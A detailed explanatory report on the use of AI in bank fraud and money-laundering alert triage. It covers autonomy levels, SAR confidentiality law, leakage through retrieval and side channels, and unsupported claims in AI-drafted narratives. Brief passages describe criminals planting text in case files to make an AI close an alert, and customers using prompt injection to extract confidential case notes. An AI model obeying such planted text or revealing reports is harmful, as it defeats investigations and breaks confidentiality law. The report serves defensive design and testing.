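# Safety and Control of AI in Bank Fraud Detection and Alert Triage

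## How does an alert become a case, and what does AI do along the way?

Banks must monitor their customers' transactions for signs of crime and report what they suspect to the authorities. Most of that work concerns fraud and money laundering. Fraud is theft by deception, in which a criminal gets into someone's account or persuades the owner to send money. Money laundering is moving the proceeds of a crime between accounts until they look like legitimate income. No bank has enough staff to read every payment, so software monitors them and raises an alert when a transaction or customer may be involved in either crime. Most alerts don't involve crime, but an analyst still has to read each one, decide whether to pursue it, and write down why. Banks have begun to use language models, the technology behind chatbots, for parts of this reading and writing.

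In an invented example, a student receives $500 from each of nine people within five days and then sends $4,500 to a company abroad. The bank's monitoring system raises an alert because many small sums coming in and one large sum going out is also a pattern seen in the accounts of money mules, people who pass on criminal money, sometimes without knowing it is criminal. But a message in the file shows that the group was booking a holiday villa. The message is an exculpatory fact, which means it points to an innocent explanation. The alert is a false positive, which means the activity that triggered it was legitimate.

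### From alert to outcome

The Paypers, a payments industry news outlet, divides the path of a money-laundering alert into detection, triage, investigation, documentation and a final decision. Software handles detection. Older systems use fixed rules, such as flagging every cash deposit above $10,000, and criminals soon learned to keep their deposits just below the threshold, according to the review *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025). Some systems also compare customers' activity with their own past, which Swift, the cooperative that runs the interbank messaging network, calls behavioural monitoring. Either method could have caught the invented student, because nine senders in five days might trip a rule and $4,500 to a foreign company would stand out against most students' spending.

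Triage is the first review, in which an analyst either closes the alert or escalates it to a full investigation. Vendors often call these two stages Level 1 and Level 2. During the investigation, the analyst builds a case file of everything the bank has gathered on the alert. The file contains identity checks and customer records (known as KYC, for "know your customer"), account history, details of counterparties, devices and logins, messages, and notes on earlier alerts. The analyst then documents the reasoning for either closing the alert or filing a report, since an auditor may later ask about both.

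A case can have more than one outcome. The bank can close the alert, hold a payment that has not yet left, or restrict the account so that no money goes out. It can also file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report of suspected crime, which goes to the National Crime Agency in Britain and to FinCEN, a unit of the Treasury, in the United States. Australia calls it a suspicious matter report. American banks must generally file one when they identify a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The invented student's $4,500 transfer is just under that threshold. An analyst cannot tell from the amount alone whether it is the price of a villa or was chosen to stay under the threshold.

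Investigation and documentation account for most of the cost, and backlogs build up there, according to The Paypers. How long a suspicious activity report (SAR) takes is disputed. A Bank Policy Institute survey found an average of 21.41 hours per SAR, ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. Critics of FinCEN's estimate say it leaves out the time spent reviewing alerts and turning them into cases. The institute has an interest in a high number, however. Court (2026), its general counsel, described it to Congress in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* as a research and advocacy group supported by banks that hold more than $100 billion in US assets.

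### Fraud runs on a shorter clock

Investigating suspected money laundering can take days or weeks, because the money has usually moved already and the suspicion comes from a pattern over time. Fraud checks often have to be quicker, because the victim may never recover a payment once it reaches an account a criminal controls. The bank therefore tries to decide before the money leaves, in about a second for a card purchase and perhaps a few hours for a transfer on hold.

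In authorised push payment fraud, criminals trick customers into making the transfer themselves. British victims lost £576.4 million to it in 2025, according to a figure from the trade body UK Finance cited in The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches AI Scam Intelligence agent*. The article describes a tool from Starling, a British app-based bank, that works only before the customer pays. If a customer tells it they plan to send £3,000 for a new partner's flight, the tool asks how the two met and why the partner cannot pay. If the answers fit a known scam, it advises the customer to talk to the bank's support team.

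The bank can ask such things because the customer is the likely victim. In a laundering case the customer is the suspect, and the law generally forbids tipping them off about a report or an investigation. Mistakes in laundering cases are also harder to discover. A customer whose card is wrongly declined calls the bank within minutes, but one named in a mistaken SAR will usually never hear of it. When an analyst closes an alert on real laundering, it may be years before anyone notices, if anyone does.

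The invented student's payment could go to either desk. The bank has to decide whether to hold the $4,500 while it is still pending and then, a week later, whether to report it.

### The model that scores and the model that writes

Two different kinds of software are used along this path, and marketing material tends to call both AI. The first, a scoring model, is used for detection. It takes in structured data, such as amounts, times, countries and links between accounts, and outputs a number. The bank chooses a threshold, and a score above it becomes an alert. Engineers often train these models on past cases with known outcomes, which are scarce. Nie and colleagues report that confirmed suspicious cases make up less than 1% of all transactions. In its usual form, a scoring model produces no text and would not receive the message about the villa as input.

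Whoever sets the threshold decides which activity no person will review. In September 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the broker Merrill Lynch $7.5 million after a risk-score threshold kept potentially suspicious activity from reaching human investigators, according to International Business Times UK's *Merrill Lynch Fined $7.5M After Its System Flagged Suspicious Transactions* (2026).

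Banks still mainly use older kinds of AI. In a Chartis Research survey, one in three banks had AI in full operation for fraud prevention, and over 20% had it in full operation for monitoring transactions for money laundering. Traditional machine learning and text-processing methods were the most common, but 92% of the banks planned to spend more on generative AI, which includes language models.

Banks use a language model once there is a case file to read. It is a very large statistical model, trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, a fragment of a word at a time. Given a case file and an instruction to summarise it, the model continues the text with something that reads like a summary. It draws on the text it is given and on general patterns from training, so it cannot take account of a record that nobody supplied. The basic process does not check sentences against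 the bank's ledger, and a mistake can read as fluently as a correct sentence. The bank's instructions and the customer's messages also reach the model as one run of text. Developers mark which is which and train the model to respect the marks, but this learned behaviour can fail.

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools over several steps. The model writes a request, such as one for the student's last ninety days of transactions. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then writes either another request or its conclusion. Starling's deputy chief information officer says in TechRadar's *We’ve removed the biggest barrier to customer AI adoption* that "If Gen AI does the thinking, then agentic AI does the doing". What an agent can do depends on the tools that the bank has connected. An agent with only a search tool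 can look things up, while one that also has a tool for changing a case's status can close an alert.

### Four levels of AI role

The harm a wrong sentence causes depends on what happens after the model writes it, and it helps to distinguish four levels.

1. Drafting: the AI summarises the file or writes the first version of a SAR, and a person works out what to do with the case.
2. Recommending: the AI also proposes an outcome, which a person accepts or rejects.
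3. Automatic closure: the AI closes the alert without a person reviewing it first.
4. Acting on accounts: the AI itself holds a payment or restricts an account.

In the invented student's case, an AI that drafts writes a paragraph for an analyst to read, and one that recommends adds "escalate" or "close" at the end. Automatic closure would suit this student, but it could also close a case that looks the same and does involve a mule. When the AI acts on accounts, the risk falls on the innocent customer again, who may not find out until the day the villa payment is due.

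The AI's level of autonomy depends more on how the bank sets up the system than on the model inside it. Sigma360, a vendor, sells an agent that checks possible matches between customers and risk data. The bank can configure it either to recommend an outcome or to close alerts by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Sigma360 AI Investigator Agent reduces manual reviews* (2025). Genpact, an outsourcing company, offers a product that only makes recommendations. It coordinates several agents that separately examine customer behaviour, transactions, the customer's profile and earlier alerts, then proposes a next step. An analyst must approve any regulated action, according to The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews*.

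Banks have a financial incentive to give AI more of the work. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* estimates that AI that supports human investigators raises productivity by 15 to 20%, while agents that do the whole task, with people kept for exceptions, oversight and coaching, raise it by 200 to 2,000%. McKinsey cites only its own experience for these figures, and it sells advice on such projects. Even if the figures are wrong, the time analysts spend reading limits what a bank can save as long as they have to read every file.

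### Two deployments of October 2026

Starling has deployed an agent that investigates an alert from the bank's monitoring systems, writes the audit trail and issues a decision, all within 17 seconds. The agent runs inside the bank's core system, which gives it direct access to transactions and past behaviour, The Paypers reports. Starling is also training a separate scoring model on more than 15 billion anonymised transactions and plans to use it first for fraud detection, from early 2027, according to The Paypers' *Starling, NVIDIA build AI model on UK sovereign cloud*.

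The details Starling has not disclosed matter more than the 17-second figure, which measures the agent's speed and not the quality of its decisions. According to The Paypers, the bank has not disclosed how far people review those decisions, so an outsider cannot tell whether the agent recommends closures or carries them out. The phrase "issues a decision" could mean either. Starling has also not disclosed its alert volumes, its false-positive rates or how long an investigation took before. The Paypers says the bank owns the model, but also says the bank has not revealed whether the agent uses an outside company's language model.

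In 2024 the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, fined the bank £28,959,426 over its sanctions screening and for repeatedly opening accounts for high-risk customers in breach of a requirement. According to The Paypers, the faults included a lack of management information on sanctions alert volumes and the lack of a formal method for testing and calibrating the screening systems. Those failings ended in 2023, and sanctions screening is a different process from the one the agent now handles, but the record still gives this bank more reason than most to publish its numbers.

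FIS (2026), an American supplier of banking software, describes tighter controls in the release for its anti-money laundering (AML) Investigations Agent. FIS built the agent with support from Anthropic, whose Claude models it uses, and in October 2026 opened sales to any bank based in the United States. By FIS's description, the agent only makes recommendations, and no case closes until an analyst explicitly confirms it. Each statement links to the record it is based on, and the system logs the recommendation, the reasoning and the analyst's decision. Neither this release nor the coverage of Starling's agent describes an AI that freezes accounts.

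The time savings that FIS advertises are projections. Amalgamated Bank, a New York bank that helped design the agent and is now deploying it, compared its current workflows with the abilities it expects the agent to have. It estimated cuts of more than 90% in Level 1 review time, about 98% in Level 2 investigation time, and more than 80% in the time it takes to write a SAR narrative. The Paypers (2026) notes that none of these figures was measured in live use, and in November PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* still listed the 98% as a projection.

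McKinsey claims to have seen banks cut human processing time in such investigations by more than 40%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. McKinsey is also an interested party, but its figure at least describes past results. The 98% figure is in tension with the promise of human control, because it would leave the analyst six minutes of a five-hour investigation to follow the source links, judge the evidence and take responsibility for the outcome.

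FIS gave no error rates in the release, so readers cannot tell how often the agent's statements fail to match their sources or how often analysts overrule it. FIS was also inconsistent in its May 2026 announcement, where it promised to shorten investigations "from days to minutes" in one place and "from hours to minutes" in another. That announcement named BMO, a large Canadian bank, and Amalgamated as early users. The October release names only Amalgamated and does not explain the change.

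### Where the 90 to 95% comes from

FIS bases part of its case for the agent on a figure common in the industry, that between 90 and 95% of alerts are false positives. It credits the figure to the research firm Datos Insights, 2023. Datos Insights' *Are You Too Negative About False Positives?* refers to a survey of anti-money-laundering professionals that the firm conducted that year, which is the most likely source. If so, the figure rests on what these professionals report about their systems, which is weaker evidence than a count of alerts that someone investigated to establish whether each was a false positive.

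Other estimates are similar and no firmer. Swift gives a range of roughly 70 to 95%, with 2 to 10% of alerts leading to a report, and warns that such data is "difficult to collate". Nie and colleagues write of rates above 95% in rule-based systems but have no data of their own. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a Bank Policy Institute survey, comes closest to a count. The participating institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about four SARs for every hundred alerts.

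The other 96 alerts are not necessarily false, because alerts and SARs do not correspond one to one. One SAR can draw on several alerts, and some SARs begin with an employee's suspicion, without an alert. An analyst who closes an alert has found too little to report but has not shown that the customer is innocent. A SAR does not establish guilt either. At the institutions that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. Banks may also file SARs that they do not believe are warranted. Baer (2017) told Congress that compliance officers raise alerts and file reports defensively, to protect themselves in case a customer later proves to be a criminal.

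"False-positive rate" has two meanings, which can mislead anyone comparing products. The industry uses it for the share of alerts that turn out to be legitimate, while in statistics it means the share of legitimate items that the system flags. If a bank has a million transactions in a month and 1,000 alerts, each on a single transaction, and 950 of those alerts are false, its rate is 95% by the industry's definition and just under 0.1% by the statistical one.

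Good evidence shows that the great majority of alerts lead to no report, but "90 to 95% false" is a rough industry estimate and should be quoted as one. Most of the people in these case files have done nothing wrong. If nine alerts in ten are false, an AI triage program that closes every alert is right nine times in ten and catches nobody, so a high accuracy figure is close to worthless by itself.

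### Four ways the AI can fail

The AI can leak confidential material, for instance by mentioning an investigation when the invented student asks the bank's chat assistant why a payment is late. It can make a statement that the case file does not support, such as that the student "works for a mule network" when the records show nine payments in and one out. It can omit a fact in the customer's favor, so that the analyst reads about nine senders and a foreign company but not about the villa. Criminals can also shape what the AI reads. A real mule can fake a message about a villa or try prompt injection, which means placing text in the file that the AI will treat as an instruction to close the alert.

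## What confidential material can an AI case assistant leak?

An AI case assistant is a language model or AI agent that helps with alerts. It reads material that the customer must not see and that most of the bank's staff have no reason to see. The most sensitive item can be the fact that the bank has filed a SAR. Disclosing this can alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who report, according to FinCEN's *Maintaining the Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010).

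The absence of a report is confidential too. FINRA's *Confidentiality Requirements for Suspicious Activity Reports* (2024), guidance on arbitration from the body that oversees American brokers, prohibits disclosing information that indicates nobody has filed a SAR. If a bank could reassure every customer who had no report, the others could infer from its refusal to answer that they had one.

A suspicious activity report (SAR) contains the subject's name, address, date of birth, social security number and accounts, and a narrative of what happened, according to *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), a paper on a system that drafts SARs. The case file behind the report also covers people nobody suspects. It may include a scam victim's messages, and in the invented student's case it includes the bank details of nine friends who only paid for a holiday.

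Some alerts start when someone, such as a cashier, reports something odd. The European Union's *Confidentiality of reporting* (2024) requires member states to ensure that the national units receiving these reports can protect the identity of employees who report a suspicion. That duty falls on the authorities, but an assistant that writes "raised by the cashier at the station branch" would defeat its purpose by making the employee identifiable.

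Detection rules also need protection. If an assistant tells a real money mule that nine senders in five days triggered the alert, the next mule can avoid detection by using eight senders over a month. The bank can discuss the nine payments without revealing the rule's threshold.

### What the law forbids

A US federal statute, 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(2), forbids a bank that has reported a transaction from telling anyone involved in it about the report, or revealing information that would show it made one. The ban also covers current and former employees and contractors. The Treasury's regulation, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, goes further and forbids disclosure to anyone, with a few exceptions, including FinCEN, law enforcement, the bank's regulators and, for some purposes, the rest of the bank's corporate group. If a court or litigant demands a suspicious activity report (SAR),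 the bank must refuse and notify FinCEN.

FinCEN's 2010 advisory put the maximum penalties for unlawful disclosure at $100,000 per violation in civil cases, and at $250,000 and five years in prison in criminal ones. Neither the statute nor the regulation makes an exception for disclosure by software, so a bank should assume that a disclosure by its chat assistant counts as its own. The invented student could be the subject of a SAR even though $4,500 is below the $5,000 threshold, because the regulation lets banks report smaller sums voluntarily.

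In Britain, tipping off is a criminal offence with a maximum sentence of two years. *Tipping off*, section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, covers disclosing that someone has made a report or that a money-laundering investigation is under way or under consideration. Either disclosure is an offence only if it is likely to prejudice an investigation and the information came from business in the regulated sector, which includes banking.

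Burges Salmon's *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA “tipping off” offence* reports that R v Osmond (2026) was the first case in which the Court of Appeal examined the part of the offence about investigations. Osmond, a solicitor, had told a client that the Serious Fraud Office was asking about a London property deal. He argued that the client already knew about the wider investigation, which the press had covered extensively. The court held that a specific line of inquiry can be a separate investigation, and that prosecutors need not prove actual harm. Similarly, a bank customer may know that the fraud team is holding a payment but not that another team suspects laundering, and a chat assistant that discusses the hold can reveal that suspicion.

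Lawyers describe the mental element of the offence differently. Burges Salmon writes that it requires neither intent nor recklessness. The Law Society's *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation* says that revealing a report is a crime if the person knows or suspects that doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. Section 333A has no such words, but later sections narrow it, which probably explains the difference. The mental element is hard to apply to a chat assistant, because the manager who approved it does not know each sentence it produces. A bank would be unwise to design its controls on the assumption that the offence requires knowledge or suspicion.

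The broadest of these rules is the European Union's *Prohibition of disclosure* (2024), Article 73 of a regulation that will apply to banks from July 2027. It forbids banks from telling a customer even that they are assessing transactions for suspicion, or that they may carry out a money-laundering analysis. Unlike the British offence, it applies whether or not the disclosure is likely to do harm.

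### The joint statement of September 2026

American banks had long been unsure how much they could tell a customer whose payment they had stopped. On 2 September 2026, five US agencies addressed this in the Federal Reserve's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). Banks may discuss the transactions, documents and other facts underlying a suspicious activity report (SAR), including dates, amounts and the parties involved, as long as they do not reveal that a SAR exists. The statement explains existing law and does not change it.

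It also lists seven kinds of communication that would not usually reveal a SAR. Going by that list, an American bank's assistant could tell the invented student that the payment is late because of suspected fraud, ask what the money is for, and warn about money mule schemes. The assistant could not say "we have reported this to the authorities" or "don't worry, we haven't reported you", because staff may neither confirm nor deny a filing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify*.

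A customer who knows the reporting rules may work out from these facts that a SAR is likely. The agencies accept this and say in their statement that the facts alone do not count as revealing one. But they give no blanket protection, and they tell banks to judge communications case by case. A person can do that during a phone call, but a bank that uses a chat assistant has to make most of those judgments in advance, when it decides which records the assistant can read and which answers it can give.

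An assistant that refuses every question about a delayed payment may create risk for an American bank. Sidley's *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)* warns that American banks can no longer cite SAR confidentiality, to an examiner or in court, as the reason they said nothing. In the EU, the risk lies in answering, because telling customers that a delay may relate to suspicious activity comes close to telling them that the bank has assessed their transactions. A bank with customers in both places probably needs a different set of answers for each.

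### Prompts and logs at the provider

When a bank uses an outside company's model, each request sends a copy of confidential material outside the bank. If an analyst asks for a summary of the student's case, the bank's software sends the case file and the instruction in a prompt to the provider, whose servers run the model and return the summary. The provider may log the prompt and the answer to investigate abuse or faults, and the bank's own software may log them too. A draft SAR can therefore end up in two logs that the bank's restrictions on SARs were not designed to cover, where an engineer or an intruder might read it.

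In a May 2026 case, Community Bank in Pennsylvania discovered that someone had used an unauthorised AI application to process customer information, including names, social security numbers and dates of birth. The law firm WSGR presumes that an employee was trying to save time. The incident did not disrupt the bank's operations, but its parent company decided within two days that the volume and sensitivity of the data made it serious enough to report to investors. The company has not disclosed how many customers were affected or which application was used. WSGR's account does not mention SARs, but a fraud analyst who pasted a case file into such a tool would expose any SARs in it in the same way.

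Even with an approved tool, a bank should get a legal opinion before it sends out a draft SAR. FinCEN's *SAR Confidentiality Reminder for Internal and External Counsel of Financial Institutions* (2012) makes clear that a bank's agents and contractors must also keep SARs confidential, which would cover an AI provider working under contract. However, the regulation's exceptions do not mention such providers, so the bank should not treat the provider's duty of confidentiality as permission to share.

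The main control is a retention limit, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers after a short time or never stores them. The bank also has to block unapproved tools, or staff will bypass the limit. Similarly, the OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026) covers ways for US bank examiners to collect and store less of banks' most sensitive data.

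Deleting logs deprives engineers of the records they need to find out why a summary was wrong. The bank also cannot delete everything, because the American regulation requires it to keep each SAR and the supporting documents for five years after filing. An AI summary that an analyst relied on may well be one of those documents. The bank should therefore keep the full record under its own access rules, while the provider should keep as little as possible.

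### Retrieval across cases and permissions

Many assistants use retrieval instead of receiving a complete file. Software searches a store of documents for passages that resemble the question and adds the best matches to the prompt. The bank builds this store by copying documents from many systems into one index. If the search runs with the system's broad permissions instead of the user's, it can return passages the user could not have opened.

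Suppose the analyst on the student's case asks whether the bank has come across the foreign company before. The search finds a SAR about another customer who paid the same company, and the assistant includes it in its answer. This may be useful and lawful if the analyst handles SARs. But if a branch employee asks the same question before phoning the student, the assistant discloses the other customer's SAR to someone who speaks to customers.

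In early 2026, a Microsoft control meant to keep confidential material away from an AI assistant failed. Companies can label emails as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot Chat, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, from processing them. A coding error let Copilot pick up labelled emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026). Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February. Copilot summarised the emails even though the labels and policy were in place, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026).

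This incident shows that a bank can set a policy correctly and still be exposed when the software fails to apply it. The Drafts folder is also a likely place for a half-written email about whether to report a customer. However, the incident did not happen at a bank, and it is not evidence that Copilot showed one employee another's mail, because the folders belong to a user's own mailbox.

The control is to limit access by case and by role. Before a passage reaches the model, ordinary software checks whether the person asking is allowed to open it. Instructing the model to ignore other cases is much weaker, because the model has already received the text and might not follow the instruction. FinCEN's 2010 advisory suggested need-to-know access and a log of everyone who opens a SAR, and both measures also make sense for an AI assistant.

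Strict separation makes investigations worse, though, because laundering often becomes visible only when someone compares accounts. If three other customers under investigation have paid the company that the student paid, an assistant limited to one file cannot report it. The bank can give a small team wider access to search for such links. It must still be careful about what it shows the analyst, since a notice reading "one match, access denied" reveals that a restricted case exists.

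### A customer assistant that reads case notes

The student opens the bank's app and asks why the payment to the villa company is late. The assistant calls a tool to fetch the account record, which includes a note from the investigations team, "SAR filed Tuesday, do not alert customer". The whole note goes into the prompt, so confidentiality now depends on the model following an instruction not to mention it. The model might repeat the note, or write something like "our investigations team has finished its report", which is just as bad. A hostile customer can also try to extract the note through prompt injection.

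*CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents in business settings, includes instructions for certain agents to decline requests for other customers' private information, internal operational data and confidential company knowledge. The agent must reply politely that it cannot help because of privacy or confidentiality.

Those rules would suit many businesses but need changes in a bank. The first covers other customers' information, whereas a SAR concerns the customer who is asking. The polite refusal is also a problem, because if the assistant mentions confidentiality only to customers who have a SAR, the refusal reveals that the SAR exists.

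It is safer not to give the model the SAR flag or the case notes at all, because then nobody can persuade it to reveal them. The tool would return only fields that the bank has approved for customers, such as "payment on hold" and a reason written for the customer.

This takes work, because someone has to write the approved reason for each hold and keep it accurate. It also makes the assistant less useful. The assistant cannot tell that a case is sensitive and needs a specialist, and it may assure the student that the payment will go through tomorrow when the investigations team has decided otherwise. The tool therefore needs to supply the payment's true status, and the assistant should not predict anything beyond it.

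### Memorised reports

A bank may want to train a model on its past SARs so that new drafts follow the house style. Training adjusts the model to predict the text of those reports, so it can learn to reproduce passages that are distinctive or appear many times, including the names in them. An analyst who later starts a draft with "The customer received nine payments from" might get a continuation from a report about someone else. A permission check on documents would not catch this because the model generates the text without searching for the report.

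The risk depends on the model, the training method and how often each passage recurs in the training data, so a bank has to measure it on its own model. For example, it can plant invented reports with unique names in the training data, then prompt the trained model with their opening words and count how many of the names it reproduces. A scoring model, such as the one Starling is training, poses less of this risk because it cannot output a narrative.

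The surest control is not to train on SARs and to teach house style with invented examples, though the drafts may then be less like what the bank's investigators write. A bank that does train on real reports can replace the names with tokens, so that the foreign company becomes COMPANY_7. This makes cases harder to connect, because investigators rely on names to do that. If the company gets a new token in every file, nobody can see that three customers paid it. Using the same token in every file preserves that link, but anyone who recognises one of the cases can then identify the company in all of them.

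Replacing names with tokens can also remove evidence. Two spellings of one person's name may get different tokens and look like two people. If several of the nine senders shared the student's surname, an analyst would suspect an innocent explanation, such as a family holiday, but tokens would hide the shared surname.

Retention limits work poorly once a model has been trained on SARs. A bank can delete a SAR from its archive when the five-year retention period ends, but it cannot easily remove that report's influence from the model. It may have to retrain the model without the report.

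### Answers that change when a SAR exists

An assistant can reveal that a SAR exists without mentioning it. Suppose two customers ask, "Is there a problem with my account?" The assistant tells the customer with no SAR, "No, everything looks fine," and tells the customer with one, "I'm unable to discuss that." Neither answer is improper by itself, but a customer who compares the answer with a friend's, or with last month's, can infer why they differ. A criminal group with thirty accounts could ask the question from each account every week and stop using any account whose answer changes.

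Removing the SAR flag does not fully solve this, because a SAR leaves traces elsewhere in the record. The account may show a recent review by the financial crime team, a new risk rating or a note to route calls to a specialist. A model that receives these details may give more guarded answers, even if its input does not mention a report.

An assistant's answers can differ in length and speed as well as wording. *Whisper Leak* (2025) presents a side-channel attack on language models, one that uses by-products of a system's operation instead of its content. Its list of questions includes "Is money laundering illegal?" in dozens of phrasings. The attack does not target a bank's SAR records, but a bank should still check whether its assistant takes longer to answer when a file contains a SAR.

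The bank can remove these traces along with the flag and give everyone the same fixed answer to questions about reports and investigations. Customers learn nothing from a reply such as "we never confirm or deny whether we have made a report" if everybody receives it. But innocent customers like the student get no reassurance, which is frustrating. The fixed answer should therefore cover only reports and investigations, so that the assistant can still discuss the payment itself where the law allows it.

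### Testing for a leak with matched pairs

A bank can measure this kind of leak before customers find it. For example, it could prepare 200 pairs of customers. The customers in each pair have the same products, similar histories and the same account holds, but only one has a SAR. The holds must match because an American bank is allowed to discuss a hold, so a difference caused by the hold alone would not be this kind of leak.

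The bank asks the assistant the same questions on behalf of each customer. A guesser, either a person or a program, sees the two sets of answers in random order and picks the customer with the SAR. If the answers reveal nothing, each guess is a coin toss, and the guesser should be right about 100 times out of 200. Chance makes that number vary, with a standard deviation of the square root of 200 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 7. A score above 114, about two standard deviations over 100, therefore signals a leak. An assistant with no leak would produce such a score only about one time in fifty.

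A score far below 100 is also a warning, because a guesser who is right only 80 times has found a real difference but is drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

A passing score is weaker evidence than a failing one. Suppose the assistant plainly reveals the SAR in 20 pairs and reveals nothing in the other 180. The guesser gets those 20 right and about 90 of the rest, and the assistant passes with a score of about 110. The test would miss this leak about three times in four, even though 20 customers had learned about a report. Staff must therefore read the answers as well, and a single outright disclosure should fail the assistant whatever the score. Using more pairs also helps. With 800 pairs, the failure threshold rises to about 428, and an assistant that leaks at the same rate would exceed it about four times in five.

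The result also depends on the guesser, who should practise on other pairs first and see response times as well as text. A pair can be two copies of one invented customer, with a SAR added to only one. These copies otherwise match exactly, but they lack the reviews and changed ratings that follow a real SAR. Real customers' files include those records, but no two customers match exactly, and using their files shows confidential outcomes to whoever runs the test. A bank can start with invented customers and add the usual reviews and rating changes to the copy with the SAR.

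## When does an AI case summary claim more than the evidence shows?

Even if an assistant leaks no information, it can harm a customer by making an unsupported statement, which is a claim that the case file does not back up. If an analyst copies the statement into a suspicious activity report (SAR), the authorities may act on it.

Unsupported statements come from three different errors. In the hypothetical student's case, the AI might invent a fact by writing that the student "has two earlier alerts" when there are none. It might state an inference as a fact by writing that the student "collected funds for a third party", when the payments are real but nobody has established who the student was acting for. Or it might express more confidence than the evidence supports by calling the case "very high risk" when nobody has measured how often such cases turn out to involve laundering.

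Each error needs its own check. An analyst can find the invented alerts by searching the bank's records. That search won't catch the unsupported inference, because every amount behind it is in the file, so the analyst also has to ask whether the conclusion follows from those amounts. Checking the confidence level takes the outcomes of many cases, not just one file, because "very high risk" is wrong only if most cases with that label turn out to be innocent.

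### A correct number in a false sentence

Ordinary software can make these errors too. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a system that scores instant euro payments for signs of money laundering and drafts fragments of suspicious activity reports. Abolfadl tested the system on about 1.56 million simulated payments, so its mistakes harmed nobody.

The system explains an alert with a counterfactual, a small change that would have kept the score below the alert threshold. Some counterfactuals remove specific payments. In the student's case, one might read "without the $4,500 transfer there would have been no alert", and an investigator could look up that transfer. Others change an overall indicator, such as the number of new senders in a week, without identifying any payment.

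The software used one template for counterfactuals about payments and those about indicators, with blanks for the number of payments and a list of them. When a counterfactual concerned an indicator, there were no payments to list, so the template produced "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s):" with nothing after the colon. The zero was correct, but the sentence still presented the alert as resting on payments. Abolfadl fixed this by giving each kind its own wording. The text for indicators now states that it "is a statement about an aggregate indicator, not about any identified transaction", and that it does not by itself identify conduct to report.

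This sentence shows that a bank cannot prevent unsupported statements just by having code supply the figures. It is not evidence of how often language models invent things, because a template wrote it. The zero made the fault easy to notice, but a language model given the same input could have written "the alert rests on several related payments", which reads better and is harder to catch.

### How neutral facts become red flags

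*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a money-mule detection system in which a language model writes the explanations. The researchers work at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, and the system had been in live use for a month. A scoring model first rates each customer on 280 features, such as the number of senders in the past week. A method called SHAP then calculates how much each feature raised or lowered the score. The language model receives the ten largest contributions, the score and its percentile, and writes a list of red flags for an analyst. The researchers told it to use only those ten features and not to speculate.

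Two of the narratives were published with the analysts' verdicts. The analysts confirmed both customers as money mules, but the data don't fully support the wording of either narrative.

In the first narrative, the customer has five open accounts, and "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)". Together with a recent rise in activity, this "could indicate an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes". The 32 years are probably the customer's age, because days since birth is the scoring model's most influential feature and the narrative mentions that the customer opened an account recently. If so, the language model mistook the customer's age for the age of their accounts and used it to suggest a criminal plan. It also treated the new account as a possible sign of a sudden increase in activity, although opening an account is not a transaction.

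The second narrative begins with relevant facts, that the customer received money from 97 counterparties in 180 days and sent money to nine countries. But it then lists "a relatively low total transaction value and the age of the account" as signs of mule activity, whereas the first narrative treated an elevated transaction value as the red flag. A scoring model can legitimately learn that low values matter in one combination of features and high values in another. The narrative doesn't explain any such combination, so an analyst who reads both can't tell why a low value is suspicious in this case.

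The prompt makes this likely because it instructs the model to find suspicious patterns or red flags that explain the customer's score, whatever features the model receives. Yet a SHAP value shows only that a feature raised the score, not that the feature is evidence of a crime. The AI could describe the invented student's account as "a newly opened account used to move funds" if it were new, or as "an established account used to avoid attention" if it were old.

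The analysts' verdicts don't show that the wording was justified, because a correct conclusion can rest on bad reasons. The paper also includes no narratives about customers whom analysts cleared, the cases in which such wording would do the most harm.

The researchers' own comparison of language models also could not show how the models write about innocent people, because all 20 alerts it used concerned confirmed mules. Independent evaluators, who did not know which model had written which text, rated three models. The models' average scores for factual accuracy were 4.20, 3.65 and 2.55 out of 5, and the bank chose the best of the three. The most common mistakes included misreading the ratio of money in to money out and overstating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, even though the correct values were in the prompt.

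Analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. This is good evidence for the scoring model but weak evidence for the narratives. Analysts received the narratives before they decided, so persuasive text could have raised the confirmation rate. Zhang and colleagues had no group of analysts who judged the same alerts without the narratives.

### Agents that draft and agents that check

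*Co-Investigator AI* describes a system in which some agents write a suspicious activity report and others check it. Its developers first gave case data directly to language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were coherent for simple cases. In complex cases, the models invented interactions and transactions even when instructed not to add anything, and correcting the drafts used up the time saved.

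The developers then divided the work. One component identifies the likely type of crime, and several agents each look for one kind of pattern, such as unusually fast payments or a login from an unexpected place. Another agent turns their findings into a narrative. A checking agent compares the amounts, dates and identities in the draft with the original records and flags any mismatch for an investigator.

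This is a reasonable defence against facts that are not in the file, but a weaker one against unsupported inferences. The checking agent compares the draft's claims about risk with the findings of the pattern agents. If one of those agents had wrongly labelled the student's transfer as an attempt to hide the money's origin, the narrative would match the finding and the checking agent would miss the error.

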